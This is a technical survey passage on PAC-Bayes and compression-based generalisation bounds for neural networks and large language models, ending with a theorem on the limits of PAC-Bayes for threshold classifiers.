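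In 2018, Dziugaite and Roy tried to avoid splitting the data. They trained the prior on all of it and added a correction for using the data twice. The training used a noisy algorithm meant to satisfy differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the result. Their best certified error bound on MNIST was 0.21, for a predictor with a test error of 0.12. The privacy guarantee also held only in the limit of infinitely long training.

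### When no fixed prior is good enough

Catoni's decomposition of the expected divergence shows that the best fixed prior is the posterior averaged over all possible samples. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* that a data-dependent prior can be useful even to a learner that knows this average.

With the best fixed prior, the expected divergence is the mutual information I between the sample and the predictor. With the best prior based on m randomly chosen examples, it is the information I_m that the remaining examples add. At a fixed temperature, the data-dependent prior gives a lower expected bound whenever

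$$\frac{I_m+\ln\frac1\delta}{n-m}<\frac{I+\ln\frac1\delta}{n}.$$

So the first m examples have to account for more than their share of the information.

Their example is a linear classifier trained in one pass over 100 examples. A few input coordinates carry the label and a great many carry only noise. The algorithm adds each example to the weights with step size 1/t, so the noise from example t enters with variance proportional to 1/t². The first 24 examples contribute 98% of the noise variance in the final weights. A prior that has not seen them cannot predict this noise, and even the best fixed prior gives a vacuous bound. After conditioning on these 24 examples, the bound is about 0.15. (Here the learner chooses the first examples on purpose, so the comparison also has to allow for a difference in training error between early and late examples. In this case it is too small to matter.)

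Dziugaite and colleagues ran SGD twice from the same starting point, once on all the data and once on only the first part. Both runs began with the same examples in the same order. The larger the first part was, the better the second run predicted the final weights of the first run. This let them centre the posterior exactly on the SGD solution, which Dziugaite and Roy could not do without loosening their bound. The resulting certificate on MNIST was about 0.11 at 95% confidence. It got looser the further SGD reduced the training error, apparently because the late stages of training are hard to predict.

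They also minimised a bound directly. For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the randomised predictor had an error of about 0.20, and the certified upper bound on that error was about 0.23. Ordinary training of the same network gave an error of 0.16. Across their data sets, the predictor's error kept falling as the prior received more of the data, up to about nine-tenths.

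### Is this a train-test split?

Using most of the data to learn the prior, and then choosing a posterior that barely differs from it, resembles training a network and testing it on held-out examples. García-Pérez and colleagues argue that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10 the two are equivalent, except that the PAC-Bayes version is more complicated. They cite the experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, which they read as showing negligible divergences between posterior and prior and no gain in accuracy.

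Those experiments are enough to test the claim. The prior is centred on an ordinary network trained without the remaining n − m examples, so a Chernoff bound computed from its errors on them is valid without a KL term. The last column below gives this held-out bound at the same 96.5% confidence, assuming that the network's error on those examples equals its test error.

| Data and network | Share for prior | Objective | Prior's test error | Posterior's test error | Certificate | Held-out bound on prior |
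|:---|---:|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers | 50% | Quadratic | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | Quadratic | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% | Classic | 0.252 | 0.254 | 0.290 | 0.259 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% | λ | 0.252 | 0.231 | 0.373 | 0.259 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | Classic | 0.149 | 0.148 | 0.167 | 0.157 |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | λ | 0.149 | 0.144 | 0.212 | 0.157 |

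The held-out bound is lower in every row and also covers a single network without noise. In the runs with the lowest certificates, training the posterior barely changed the test error, as García-Pérez and colleagues say. "No gain" is too strong as a general description, because with the λ objective the 9-layer posterior improved on its prior by two percentage points. However, the certificate rose to 0.373, so it did not confirm the improvement.

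The published certificates are also slightly too low. The figures for the random prior agree with the bound, since solving kl(0.0951, p) = 0.1385 gives the reported 0.3155. The figures for learned priors agree only if n in the logarithmic term is the size of the whole training set, but the theorem allows only the examples that the prior did not use. The search over seven prior widths, six optimiser settings and five dropout rates also requires a union bound over 210 possible priors, which adds ln 210 = 5.3 to the numerator. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues left this term out as insignificant. Settings that affect only the posterior need no correction. With both corrections, the best MNIST certificate rises from 0.0155 to about 0.017, and the best CIFAR-10 certificate from 0.167 to between 0.17 and 0.18. A held-out bound would need the same union bound if the learner picked the best of 210 networks,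 which would raise it from 0.012 to 0.013.

Defenders of learned priors have two replies. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues stress that their learner trains on every example and needs no validation set, because it can choose its settings by the certificate. In more than 600 runs on a tenth of MNIST, lower certificates went with lower test errors. The argument has some support. On CIFAR-10 with 15 layers, an ordinary network trained on 95% of the data had a test error of 0.141. The prior trained on 70% had a test error of 0.149, and the λ posterior recovered about two-thirds of the difference. The small-sample experiments of Foong and colleagues also supported the argument.

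Dziugaite and colleagues concede that someone who only wants the tightest bound should use most of the data for learning and hold out a small fraction for a Hoeffding-style estimate. Their aim, however, is to understand why SGD generalises, and they call a held-out bound "useless" for that because it certifies that a classifier generalises without explaining why. A PAC-Bayes bound with a learned prior at least measures how far the data not used to learn the prior moves the weights. But when this movement is close to zero, the posterior's risk is low mostly because the prior's risk is low, and the bound doesn't explain why the prior's risk is low.

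### Certificates without a learned prior

García-Pérez and colleagues therefore went back to priors centred at random weights. They wanted to train on the PAC-Bayes-kl bound itself instead of a looser formula. Differentiating both sides of kl(r, b) = K, where b is the bound, gives the slopes of b and shows that one unit of training loss should count as much as

$$\ln\frac{b(1-r)}{r(1-b)}$$

units of K. This is the best λ/n in Catoni's bound when the kl bound takes that form. Pascal Germain and colleagues had used a similar calculation for linear classifiers in 2009. At r = 0.058 and K = 0.052, values from one of the MNIST runs, the correct weight is 1.17. The quadratic formula gives 0.72, so it discourages movement away from the prior too strongly.

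The surrogate loss has a similar effect. After the division by 11.5, the cross-entropy in these runs was about 0.28 times the error rate, so the objective gave errors too little weight. García-Pérez and colleagues found that the two were nearly proportional during training, and multiplied the slope of the loss by a running estimate of their ratio. They also tuned a factor on the divergence. Each objective updates the network using a weighted sum of the slopes of the loss and the divergence, so with the right factor they should all be able to reach the same solution.

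Here are the certificates on MNIST for a network with hidden layers of 600 units. As before, the training error comes from 150,000 networks sampled from Q.

| Objective | Plain surrogate | Rescaled surrogate | Rescaled, with tuned factor |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Quadratic | 0.425 | 0.345 | 0.315 |
| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | 0.335 | 0.329 | 0.315 |
| Exact inverse of kl | 0.356 | 0.325 | 0.315 |

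The last column supports the argument about the tuned factor. It also matches the 0.3155 that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained with the quadratic objective. The 0.425 in the first row is much worse than that published result for the same objective, so the large improvements in the first column are partly due to a weak baseline.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used small convolutional networks and the rescaled surrogate. The best certificate was 0.738, for a network with four layers and 9,946 weights, whose training error was 0.587. A network with 315,722 weights reached 0.758. With five layers, only the exact-inverse objective gave an informative certificate, 0.756, while the other two left the posterior at the prior. Deeper networks had vacuous bounds. Random guessing among ten classes has an error of 0.9, so 0.738 is informative, but the predictor is too inaccurate for practical use.

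The abstract's claim that these are "the first non-vacuous generalization bounds on CIFAR-10 for neural networks" is wrong as worded. Dziugaite and colleagues had a bound of about 0.23 in 2020, and Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had several between 0.167 and 0.373, all with learned priors. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained a non-vacuous CIFAR-10 bound in 2022 by compressing networks, with a prior that used none of the training images. The 2019 paper on PAC-Bayes with Backprop also mentions early CIFAR-10 certificates of about three times the test error, though it gives no figures. The 2025 result seems to be the first published non-vacuous certificate on CIFAR-10 for a network with Gaussian noise on every weight and a prior that used no data.

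### Trying to remove the number of weights

García-Pérez and colleagues blame the weak results on the divergence, which sums contributions from every weight even if the network has far fewer effective degrees of freedom. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) tries to avoid this by putting the prior on data distributions instead of weights.

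A Dirichlet process is a probability distribution over probability distributions. The prior here is centred on a uniform distribution and has the strength of ten imaginary examples. The posterior adds the n real examples. Drawing a data distribution and training a network on it turns the prior and posterior over data distributions into a prior and posterior over weights. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same procedure to two random quantities cannot increase the KL divergence between their distributions. So the divergence over weights is at most the divergence over data distributions, which does not depend on the size of the network.

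The paper then computes the divergence over data from the number of training images in each of 256 cells of the input space. This step breaks the proof because sorting images into cells is a form of processing, so the result cannot exceed the full divergence and need not be an upper bound on the divergence over weights. The full divergence is infinite here because a distribution drawn from the posterior gives positive probability to the exact training images, whereas one drawn from the prior almost surely gives them none.

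The reported certificates on MNIST run from 0.088 to 0.161 for networks with 7,850 to 4.2 million weights. Each certificate is the training error plus 0.087. The cells ignore the labels, so this margin would be the same if the labels were random. A network that had memorised random labels would get a certificate of about 0.09, although its true error would be 0.9. The theorem therefore cannot be right as stated, and this approach leaves the problem of the number of weights unsolved.

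### Certificates from held-out folds

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop the KL term entirely in *Escaping Parameter Space*, which certifies an ordinary network trained on all the data. They divide the training set into five folds and, for each fold, train another network on the other four. The full network can err on a new example only if the fold network errs or the two disagree. They measure disagreement on the test images, without using the labels.

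They bound the fold network's error in two steps. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels each held-out image by a vote among the training images whose representations in the network are most similar to that image's. The bound adds this classifier's error to its rate of disagreement with the fold network. At 95% confidence, the bound for the full network was 0.026 on MNIST, 0.124 on CIFAR-10 and 0.446 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

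The nearest-neighbour step helps with diagnosis because it separates the quality of the network's internal representation from that of its final layer, but it does not tighten the bound. The fold network has not seen its held-out fold, so counting its mistakes there gives a valid limit that is never larger than the sum of the other two. These certificates are held-out bounds plus a term for the difference between two training runs. They apply to a network without noise, and on CIFAR-10 they are lower than any of the PAC-Bayes certificates above, although the networks differ.

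## Deterministic networks, compression and language models

Most users want a guarantee for one fixed network, without noise in its weights. Single-draw bounds and majority votes remove some of the randomness, but they seldom cover the network that ordinary training produced. To cover it, one can prove that a little noise hardly changes its outputs, so that a bound for the noisy network also applies to the fixed one. Alternatively, one can put all of Q's mass on the fixed network, under a prior that gives it positive probability because it has a short description.

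### Noise within the margin

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest. Its margin on an example is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The quantity r_γ(w) is the fraction of training examples on which the network with weights w has a margin of at most γ. At γ = 0 this is the training error.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, add random noise to w. They require that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4 on every permitted input. If Q is the distribution of the noisy weights, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

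$$R(w)\le r_\gamma(w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)+\ln\frac{6n}{\delta}}{n-1}}.$$

Both errors belong to the network without noise. The noise appears only in the proof and in the divergence.

The proof discards the draws of noise that violate the condition and rescales the rest of Q to total probability 1. In every remaining network, each score is within γ/4 of the original, so the difference between two scores changes by less than γ/2. If the original network misclassifies a new example, the noisy one has a margin below γ/2 on it. If the noisy network has a margin of at most γ/2 on a training example, the original has a margin of at most γ. An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound relates how often the noisy networks have margins of at most γ/2 on new examples to how often they do on the training examples. Discarding up to half of Q raises the divergence to at most 2(KL(Q,P) + 1), which is why the constants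 are larger than usual.

### From noise to spectral norms

The lemma leaves open how much noise a given network can tolerate. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU units never increase the distance between two vectors, so a disturbance in one layer grows by at most the product of the spectral norms of the later layers. For a network with d layers, inputs of length at most B, and noise matrices Uᵢ whose spectral norms are at most ‖Wᵢ‖₂/d, the outputs change by at most

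$$eB\prod_{i=1}^d\|W_i\|_2\;\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}.$$

The factor e comes from (1 + 1/d)^d, which limits how much the noise can compound from layer to layer.

Neyshabur and colleagues rescale the layers to have equal spectral norms, which leaves the function of a ReLU network unchanged. The prior is a Gaussian centred at zero, and Q is a Gaussian centred at w with the same variance σ², so the divergence is ‖w‖²/2σ². They then choose the largest σ that keeps the change in the outputs below γ/4 with probability at least 1/2. For layers of width m, the resulting complexity term is of the order

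$$\frac{BSd}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(dm)\,(\rho_1+\dots+\rho_d)}{n}},$$

leaving out the terms for the confidence level. Here S is the product of the layers' spectral norms, and ρᵢ is the square of the ratio between the Frobenius norm of Wᵢ and its spectral norm. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The best σ depends on the learned weights, which the prior must not do, so the proof uses a grid of values and a union bound.

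Peter Bartlett and colleagues had proved a similar bound by a longer argument that does not use PAC-Bayes theory. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that a revised version of that bound is always at least as good as theirs.

### Why the numbers are vacuous

The constants in the proof are enough to compute the bound. For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, like Dziugaite and Roy's smallest single-layer one, and 55,000 training images, the divergence is about 9.0 million even if the weights are as favourable as the theorem allows. In that case, each matrix has a Frobenius norm equal to its spectral norm, the smallest possible value, and BS equals γ/2. (If BS were any smaller, no example could have a margin above γ.) The complexity term falls below 1 only if the divergence is below about 3,400, so this ideal network's divergence is about 2,600 times too large. Dziugaite and Roy's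 noisy network had a divergence of 5,144 and much smaller constants in its bound.

The bound is loose mainly for two reasons. First, the noise condition must hold for every input of length up to B, including inputs that every layer stretches as much as possible, and real images rarely come close to this worst case. Second, the argument puts the same amount of noise on every weight. Dziugaite and Roy instead fitted a separate noise level to each weight and measured the effect on actual images. The product of spectral norms loosens the bound further in deeper networks. Ten layers with a spectral norm of 2 multiply the divergence by 4¹⁰, or about a million, unless the margins grow as well.

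### Noise shaped to the network

Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, let the noise differ between directions in weight space. They describe the network by a sensitivity matrix A, chosen so that noise u changes no output by more than the length of Au. The noise has covariance σ²R, and they choose R to minimise an upper bound on the divergence:

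$$R=\left(I+\frac{16\kappa\|w\|^2}{\gamma^2}A^\top A\right)^{-1},\qquad \kappa\approx4.05.$$

Directions get little noise if they strongly affect the output, and as much noise as the prior has if they do not affect it. Working with the length of Au also removes the factor ln(dm), which came from bounding the spectral norm of random matrices.

Substituting this R into the divergence gives a simple result:

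$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\frac12\sum_j\ln\left(1+\frac{16\kappa\|w\|^2a_j^2}{\gamma^2}\right),$$

where the aⱼ² are the eigenvalues of AᵀA, one for each direction. A direction with no effect on the output adds nothing.

For an ordinary fully connected network, Yi and colleagues use a diagonal A, which treats all directions within a layer as equally sensitive. Every weight then adds to the divergence. With the same favourable weights as before, it adds about 3.1 nats, and all 471,000 weights add up to 1.5 million. This is a sixth of the earlier figure but still more than 400 times too large. (The simplified rate that Yi and colleagues state for this case contains m² where the older bound has m ln(dm), so it looks worse than it is.)

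If only ten directions per layer mattered, the divergence for these favourable weights would be about 42 and the bound would be useful. But noise in all other directions would have to leave the outputs unchanged for every permitted input. Yi and colleagues point out that the diagonal version is necessary for a network whose architecture does not enforce such a structure. Convolutional networks are better candidates because they apply the same few weights at every position in an image.

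### Paying for a network by the bit

Compression needs no margin or noise condition. As in the Occam bound, a network that takes l bits to describe can have prior weight 2^−l, so putting all of Q's mass on it gives a KL divergence of l ln 2 ≈ 0.693l. The learner must choose the code before seeing the data, and no codeword may be the beginning of another, or the weights could add up to more than 1. Compressed files do not usually mark their own end, so the prior must also cover their length, which adds a small term such as 2 ln l. PAC-Bayes theory improves on the Occam bound here by supplying tighter inequalities and letting the learner combine compression with noise.

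The bound depends mainly on the number of bits per training example, b = l/n. In a large sample the other terms are negligible and K is about 0.693b. For a network that makes no training mistakes, the kl bound 1 − e^−K then becomes 1 − 2^−b.

| Bits per training example | Bound at training error 0 | Bound at training error 0.2 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.759 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.372 |
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.250 |

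Stored at 32 bits per weight, the network with 600 hidden units takes 274 bits per training image. To get down to 0.1 bits per image, it would have to fit in about 690 bytes.

### Compressed image networks

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) applied standard compression methods to trained networks. They removed 98.5% of the weights of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, and rounded the rest to 16 shared values. The compressed file contained the positions of the remaining weights, the list of shared values, and a 4-bit index into that list for each remaining weight.

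They also added Gaussian noise to the remaining weights. As in Hinton and van Camp's coding scheme, this shortens the description because it no longer has to specify the weights exactly. On ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the noise reduced the effective size of a MobileNet from 452 to 350 KiB.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, built compression into the training. They wrote the D weights of a network as

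$$\theta=\theta_0+Pv,$$

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is here a fixed random matrix, and v is a vector of far fewer than D numbers. Anyone with the random seed can regenerate θ₀ and P, so the code has to contain only v. Training adjusts v and a short list of values to which its entries are rounded, and a variable-length code stores common values in fewer bits. A harder task needs a longer v.

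All of these bounds have 95% confidence.

| Work | Data and network | Compressed size | Bits per image | Error bound |
|:---|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zhou | MNIST, LeNet-5 with noise | 6.23 KiB | 0.85 | 46% |
| Lotfi | MNIST, LeNet-5 | 0.38 KB | 0.05 | 11.6% |
| Zhou | ImageNet, SqueezeNet | 0.47 MiB | 3.1 | 98.6% |
| Zhou | ImageNet, MobileNet with noise | 350 KiB | 2.2 | 96.5% |
| Lotfi | ImageNet, MobileViT | 46.3 KB | 0.29 | 93.5% |

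Random guessing on ImageNet has an error of 99.9%, so all three ImageNet bounds are narrowly non-vacuous. Lotfi and colleagues give 93.5% in their tables and 94.1% in the text. Zhou's two noisy networks are randomised predictors, while the other three are deterministic.

Both groups use Catoni's inequality. Zhou and colleagues cite his Theorem 1.2.6, but their formula is the version with a grid, which allows the learner to choose λ after seeing the data. The choice of inequality matters because the divergence is larger than the number of examples. For the noisy MobileNet, which had a training error of 35%, McAllester's square-root bound would be about 1.23, which is vacuous.

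On ImageNet, Lotfi's network is almost eight times smaller than Zhou's, but its bound is only three percentage points better. The bound and the size together imply that the smaller network has a training error of roughly three-quarters, so its description is short partly because it has learned much less.

The bounds are more informative when compared across tasks. On CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 58.2% when training from scratch and 35.1% when starting from a network already trained on ImageNet. Starting from a trained network shortens the description of what remains to be learned. When they shuffled the labels, no v had both a short description and high accuracy, and the bound was 100%. They also found similar bounds for SGD and for training on the full data set at every step (74.7% and 75.3% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and 11.6% and 11.2% on MNIST), so the noise in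 SGD does not seem necessary for finding compressible networks.

Their CIFAR-10 bound fell to 16.6% when they learned the prior from part of the data. They concluded, as García-Pérez and colleagues later did, that such bounds add little to testing the prior on held-out data. They therefore relied on priors chosen without training images when they tried to explain generalisation.

A compression bound covers the network after compression. Lotfi and colleagues leave open how to bound the error of the original network.

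### Documents as data points

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the preceding text. The usual loss is the log loss on the actual next token, measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) had to deal with this loss having no upper limit and with successive tokens not being independent.

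Smoothing the predictions limits the loss. The certificate covers the smoothed model, which picks a token uniformly from the vocabulary of size V with probability α and otherwise follows the original model. Every token then has probability at least α/V. With V = 50,000 and α = 0.1, the loss on any token is at most 18.9 bits, and smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits to it.

To obtain independent examples, they treated each document as one data point and its average loss per token as the loss. They used the Occam bound rather than Catoni's and multiplied its complexity term by the range Δ of the loss.

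There are far fewer documents than parameters. Suppose there are ten million documents, the loss has a range of 19 bits, and the complexity term may be at most 5 bits. The model can then take up at most 0.2 bits per document, or 250 kilobytes in total. For a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, this is 0.016 bits per parameter.

Lotfi and colleagues reached such sizes with a method called SubLoRA. LoRA represents the change in a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, a product of rank 4 has 6,144 free parameters instead of 589,824. SubLoRA then confines those parameters to a random subspace, as in the image work. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including one with more than 800 million parameters.

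These bounds limit the average loss on new documents drawn from the same source as the training documents. They do not cover text from other sources, and the compressed models perform poorly. The same group later described the output of its model with the best bound as ungrammatical.

### Tokens as data points

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, used tokens rather than documents as the data points, which gives a far larger sample. Tokens in the same document depend on one another, so the proof needs a substitute for the usual assumption of independence.

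Fix a model h and read the training text from left to right. Before each token, the preceding text determines an expected loss for h. The actual loss may be higher or lower, but given the preceding text the difference has mean zero. A running total of such differences is a martingale, like the winnings of a gambler in fair games whose stakes may depend on earlier results. Azuma's inequality gives martingales with bounded steps the same kind of tail as Hoeffding's inequality gives independent losses. The weighted union bound then extends the result to all models in the code:

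$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_h(X_i)\mid x_{<i}\big]\le r(h)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac1{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

Here n is the number of tokens, ℓ_h is the loss of h, and x_{<i} is the text before token i.

The left side is the average loss the model would have if, at every point in the training text, the preceding words stayed the same and the source supplied a fresh next token. It is not the loss on new documents. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this is still a demanding test because many words could plausibly follow most contexts. They approximated this quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. That is weak evidence, since larger models in one family tend to be better at everything. The guarantee fits antibody design more naturally, because biologists start from known sequences and propose changes to them.

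With so many data points, rounding the weights of a trained model is enough. The table shows bounds for publicly available LLaMA 2 models at two bits per weight, evaluated on 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Bits per training token | Bound on loss (bits) | Bound on top-1 error |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.012 | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.022 | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.117 | 6.39 | 58.3% |
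| Random guessing | | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The top-1 error is the proportion of tokens that differ from the model's first choice. The complexity term in the bound on this error is about 6 percentage points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. The largest model fits the text better, but the extra bits needed to describe it raise the bound by more than the better fit lowers it.

Nobody outside Meta knew exactly what text the LLaMA models were trained on, but the theorem does not require this knowledge. It covers every model the code can describe, however the model was found, as long as the code does not depend on the evaluation text.

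The bounds also show that GPT-2 has learned more than the frequencies of short word sequences. With one preceding token visible, a quantised GPT-2 had a bound of 11.1 bits, slightly worse than the 10.5 bits for a table of token pairs. With four preceding tokens visible, the bound was 7.9 bits for GPT-2 and 22.4 bits for the corresponding table, which needs far more storage.

A better bound on this loss does not mean a more useful model. The chat versions of LLaMA 2 had worse bounds than the base versions, because training for dialogue moves a model away from predicting ordinary text.

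### Do larger models have better guarantees?

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models with about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation. At b bits per parameter, the divergence per token is then

$$C\approx\frac{b\ln2}{20},$$

which does not depend on the size of the model.

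They replaced Azuma's inequality with one in the style of David Freedman, which takes the variance of the loss into account. The true variance is unknown, so they measure how far each loss falls from the loss that the model itself expects when it draws the next token from its own predictions. In nats per token, the limit on the loss of the compressed and smoothed model is

$$r(h)+C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt C+\sqrt{2C}+\text{rounding loss},$$

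where r(h) is the training loss before compression, Σ measures the variation of the loss, √(2C) is the cost of smoothing, and the rounding loss is the increase in training loss from storing the weights in b bits. The largest complexity term is now proportional to C instead of √C.

They tested this on the Pythia models, using four bits per parameter. The terms below use a vocabulary of 50,000 and their fitted formula for Σ.

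| Term | 70 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|:---|---:|---:|
| C ln V | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| √(2C) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Σ√C | 0.28 | 0.12 |

The rounding loss is a fraction of a nat and also falls with size. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, was excluded because the rounding failed on it. The gap between training loss and bound therefore shrinks as models grow, which matches the paper's title, but most of it stays constant when the number of bits per parameter is fixed. The gap would vanish only if larger models needed fewer and fewer bits per parameter.

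Finzi and colleagues estimated how much information a language model absorbs during training. For each token, they subtracted the final model's loss from the loss during training, then added up the differences. The total grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. But this estimate does not correspond to an actual code for the model, so it cannot give a valid bound.

### A code for the training run

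In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) supplied a valid code with similar behaviour. It describes how to train the model instead of listing its weights.

A "student" model generates candidate batches of training text from its current predictions, using a random seed that the recipient also has. A "teacher" model, trained on real text, selects one candidate so that the selected batch is distributed like the teacher's own output. The message contains only the number of the selected candidate. The student then trains on that batch, and the process repeats. The recipient, who starts from the same untrained student, can regenerate each selected batch and repeat every training step without the teacher.

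If the teacher and student agree, the first candidate is enough and the message is only a few bits long. In general, each batch takes slightly more bits than the divergence of the teacher's distribution from the student's. The total depends on how much the student still has to learn, not directly on the number of parameters.

For models with 20 tokens per parameter, the code takes about one bit per parameter, and less as the models grow. At one bit, C ln V is 0.38 and √(2C) is 0.26, compared with 1.50 and 0.53 at four bits. The bounds were tighter than those from four-bit rounding, even when Qiu and colleagues assumed that rounding does not harm the model. At a fixed loss, larger models had shorter codes. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was tightest after about one pass and then got worse, although the training loss kept falling.

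The certificate covers the smoothed student, not the teacher, and like the other token bounds it applies to fresh tokens in contexts from the training text. Qiu and colleagues did not produce the messages, because finding the right candidate takes time exponential in the divergence. Instead, they sampled batches directly from the teacher, computed an upper bound on the expected code length, and showed that the actual length would be close to the expected length.

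### Fine-tuning and prompts

If a model was trained before the new data arrived, the learner has to describe only its changes to that model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this to training in which a program checks a model's answers and rewards correct ones. The prior favours updates to the pretrained weights that have short descriptions. Training sets can be small in this setting, and with 10,000 problems and a limit of 0.1 bits per problem, the description of the update has to fit in 125 bytes. The bound also requires that the pretrained model, and therefore the prior, does not depend on those problems, so it does not apply if they were in the model's training text.

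A prompt is even shorter. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), as its title suggests, aims at guarantees from few examples, and it relies on more informative priors over prompts. Suppose a learner tries many prompts on 1,000 examples of a two-class task and keeps a 20-token prompt with an error of 0.2. Under a uniform prior over 50,000 tokens, the prompt's negative log probability is 216 nats, and the kl bound on its error at 99% confidence is 0.526, which is worse than guessing. If a language model serves as the prior and the prompt's tokens have an average negative log probability of 2 nats, the total is 40 nats and the bound is 0.342. The guarantee applies to the full-precision model with that prompt, without smoothing, on new examples of the same task.

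## Threshold classifiers: a learnable class on which the bound fails

Better priors, longer training or shorter codes might tighten most of the loose bounds on neural networks. But for threshold classifiers, a very simple class of predictors, no learning algorithm and no prior fixed before the sample can guarantee a tight bound. A threshold classifier labels a number positive if it reaches a cut-off and negative otherwise, as when a temperature of 38 °C or more is diagnosed as fever.

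### Learning a cut-off

The class has VC dimension 1, because a cut-off can give a single input either label, but no cut-off labels the smaller of two inputs positive and the larger negative.

Suppose that the labels follow a true cut-off t without noise, and that the learner uses the smallest positive training example as its own cut-off. It then errs only on inputs between t and that example. Take the stretch of inputs from t upwards that has probability ε. If at least one training example falls in the stretch, the error is at most ε. All n examples miss it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ requires

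$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

Ninety examples are enough to guarantee an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence. With 1,000 examples, the error is at most 0.0046 at the same confidence, which is also the limit for a predictor fixed in advance that makes no training mistakes. Other learners that fit the sample may err on either side of t, so their bound uses δ/2 in place of δ. For them, 104 examples are enough for the 5% guarantee, and the limit with 1,000 examples is 0.0053. None of these numbers depends on how many cut-offs there are.

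(As *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (2019) points out, the version of this proof in two textbooks has a flaw. It needs a stretch with probability exactly ε, and there may be none if the inputs are whole numbers. The shortest stretch with probability at least ε works instead.)

### A grid of cut-offs

Now let the prior be uniform over a grid of N cut-offs. If the learner picks one of them, the divergence of its posterior from the prior is ln N. The table shows the PAC-Bayes-kl bound for 1,000 examples, no training mistakes and 99% confidence.

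| Cut-offs on the grid | KL(Q,P) | PAC-Bayes-kl bound | Direct argument |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 44.4 | 0.052 | 0.005 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 693 | 0.504 | 0.005 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 6,931 | 0.999 | 0.005 |

The learner can do better by spreading Q over every cut-off that fits the sample. If the inputs are spread evenly over a fine grid, the gap between the largest negative and the smallest positive example covers about 2/n of the grid. The divergence is then about ln(n/2) = 6.2, however fine the grid is.

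This depends on the inputs being distributed like the prior. For any prior the learner fixes over the cut-offs, some cut-off k has weight at most 1/N. Suppose that half of all inputs equal k − 1 and are negative, and the other half equal k and are positive. Only the cut-off k separates them, and every other cut-off is wrong on half the inputs. A randomised predictor with a true risk of 0.05 must therefore give k a weight of 0.9, so its divergence from the prior is at least 0.9 ln N − 0.33.

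A prior chosen with knowledge of the data distribution would avoid this problem by putting all its weight on k.

### The theorem of Livni and Moran

Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved that even such priors are not enough in general. For every learning algorithm, every sample size n and every number M, there is a data distribution, with labels given by a true cut-off, such that for every prior P, with probability at least 1/16 over the training sample,

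$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)>M\quad\text{or}\quad R(Q)>\tfrac14.$$

The distribution depends on the algorithm, and the prior may depend on both because it is chosen last. The algorithm may add noise or output classifiers that are not thresholds.

Any learner that fits the sample has an error of at most 1/4 with 99% confidence after 19 examples. For such a learner, the divergence must exceed M on at least 5% of samples, so no bound based on the divergence can be informative with 99% confidence. As stated, the theorem does not rule out a small divergence on 90% of samples.

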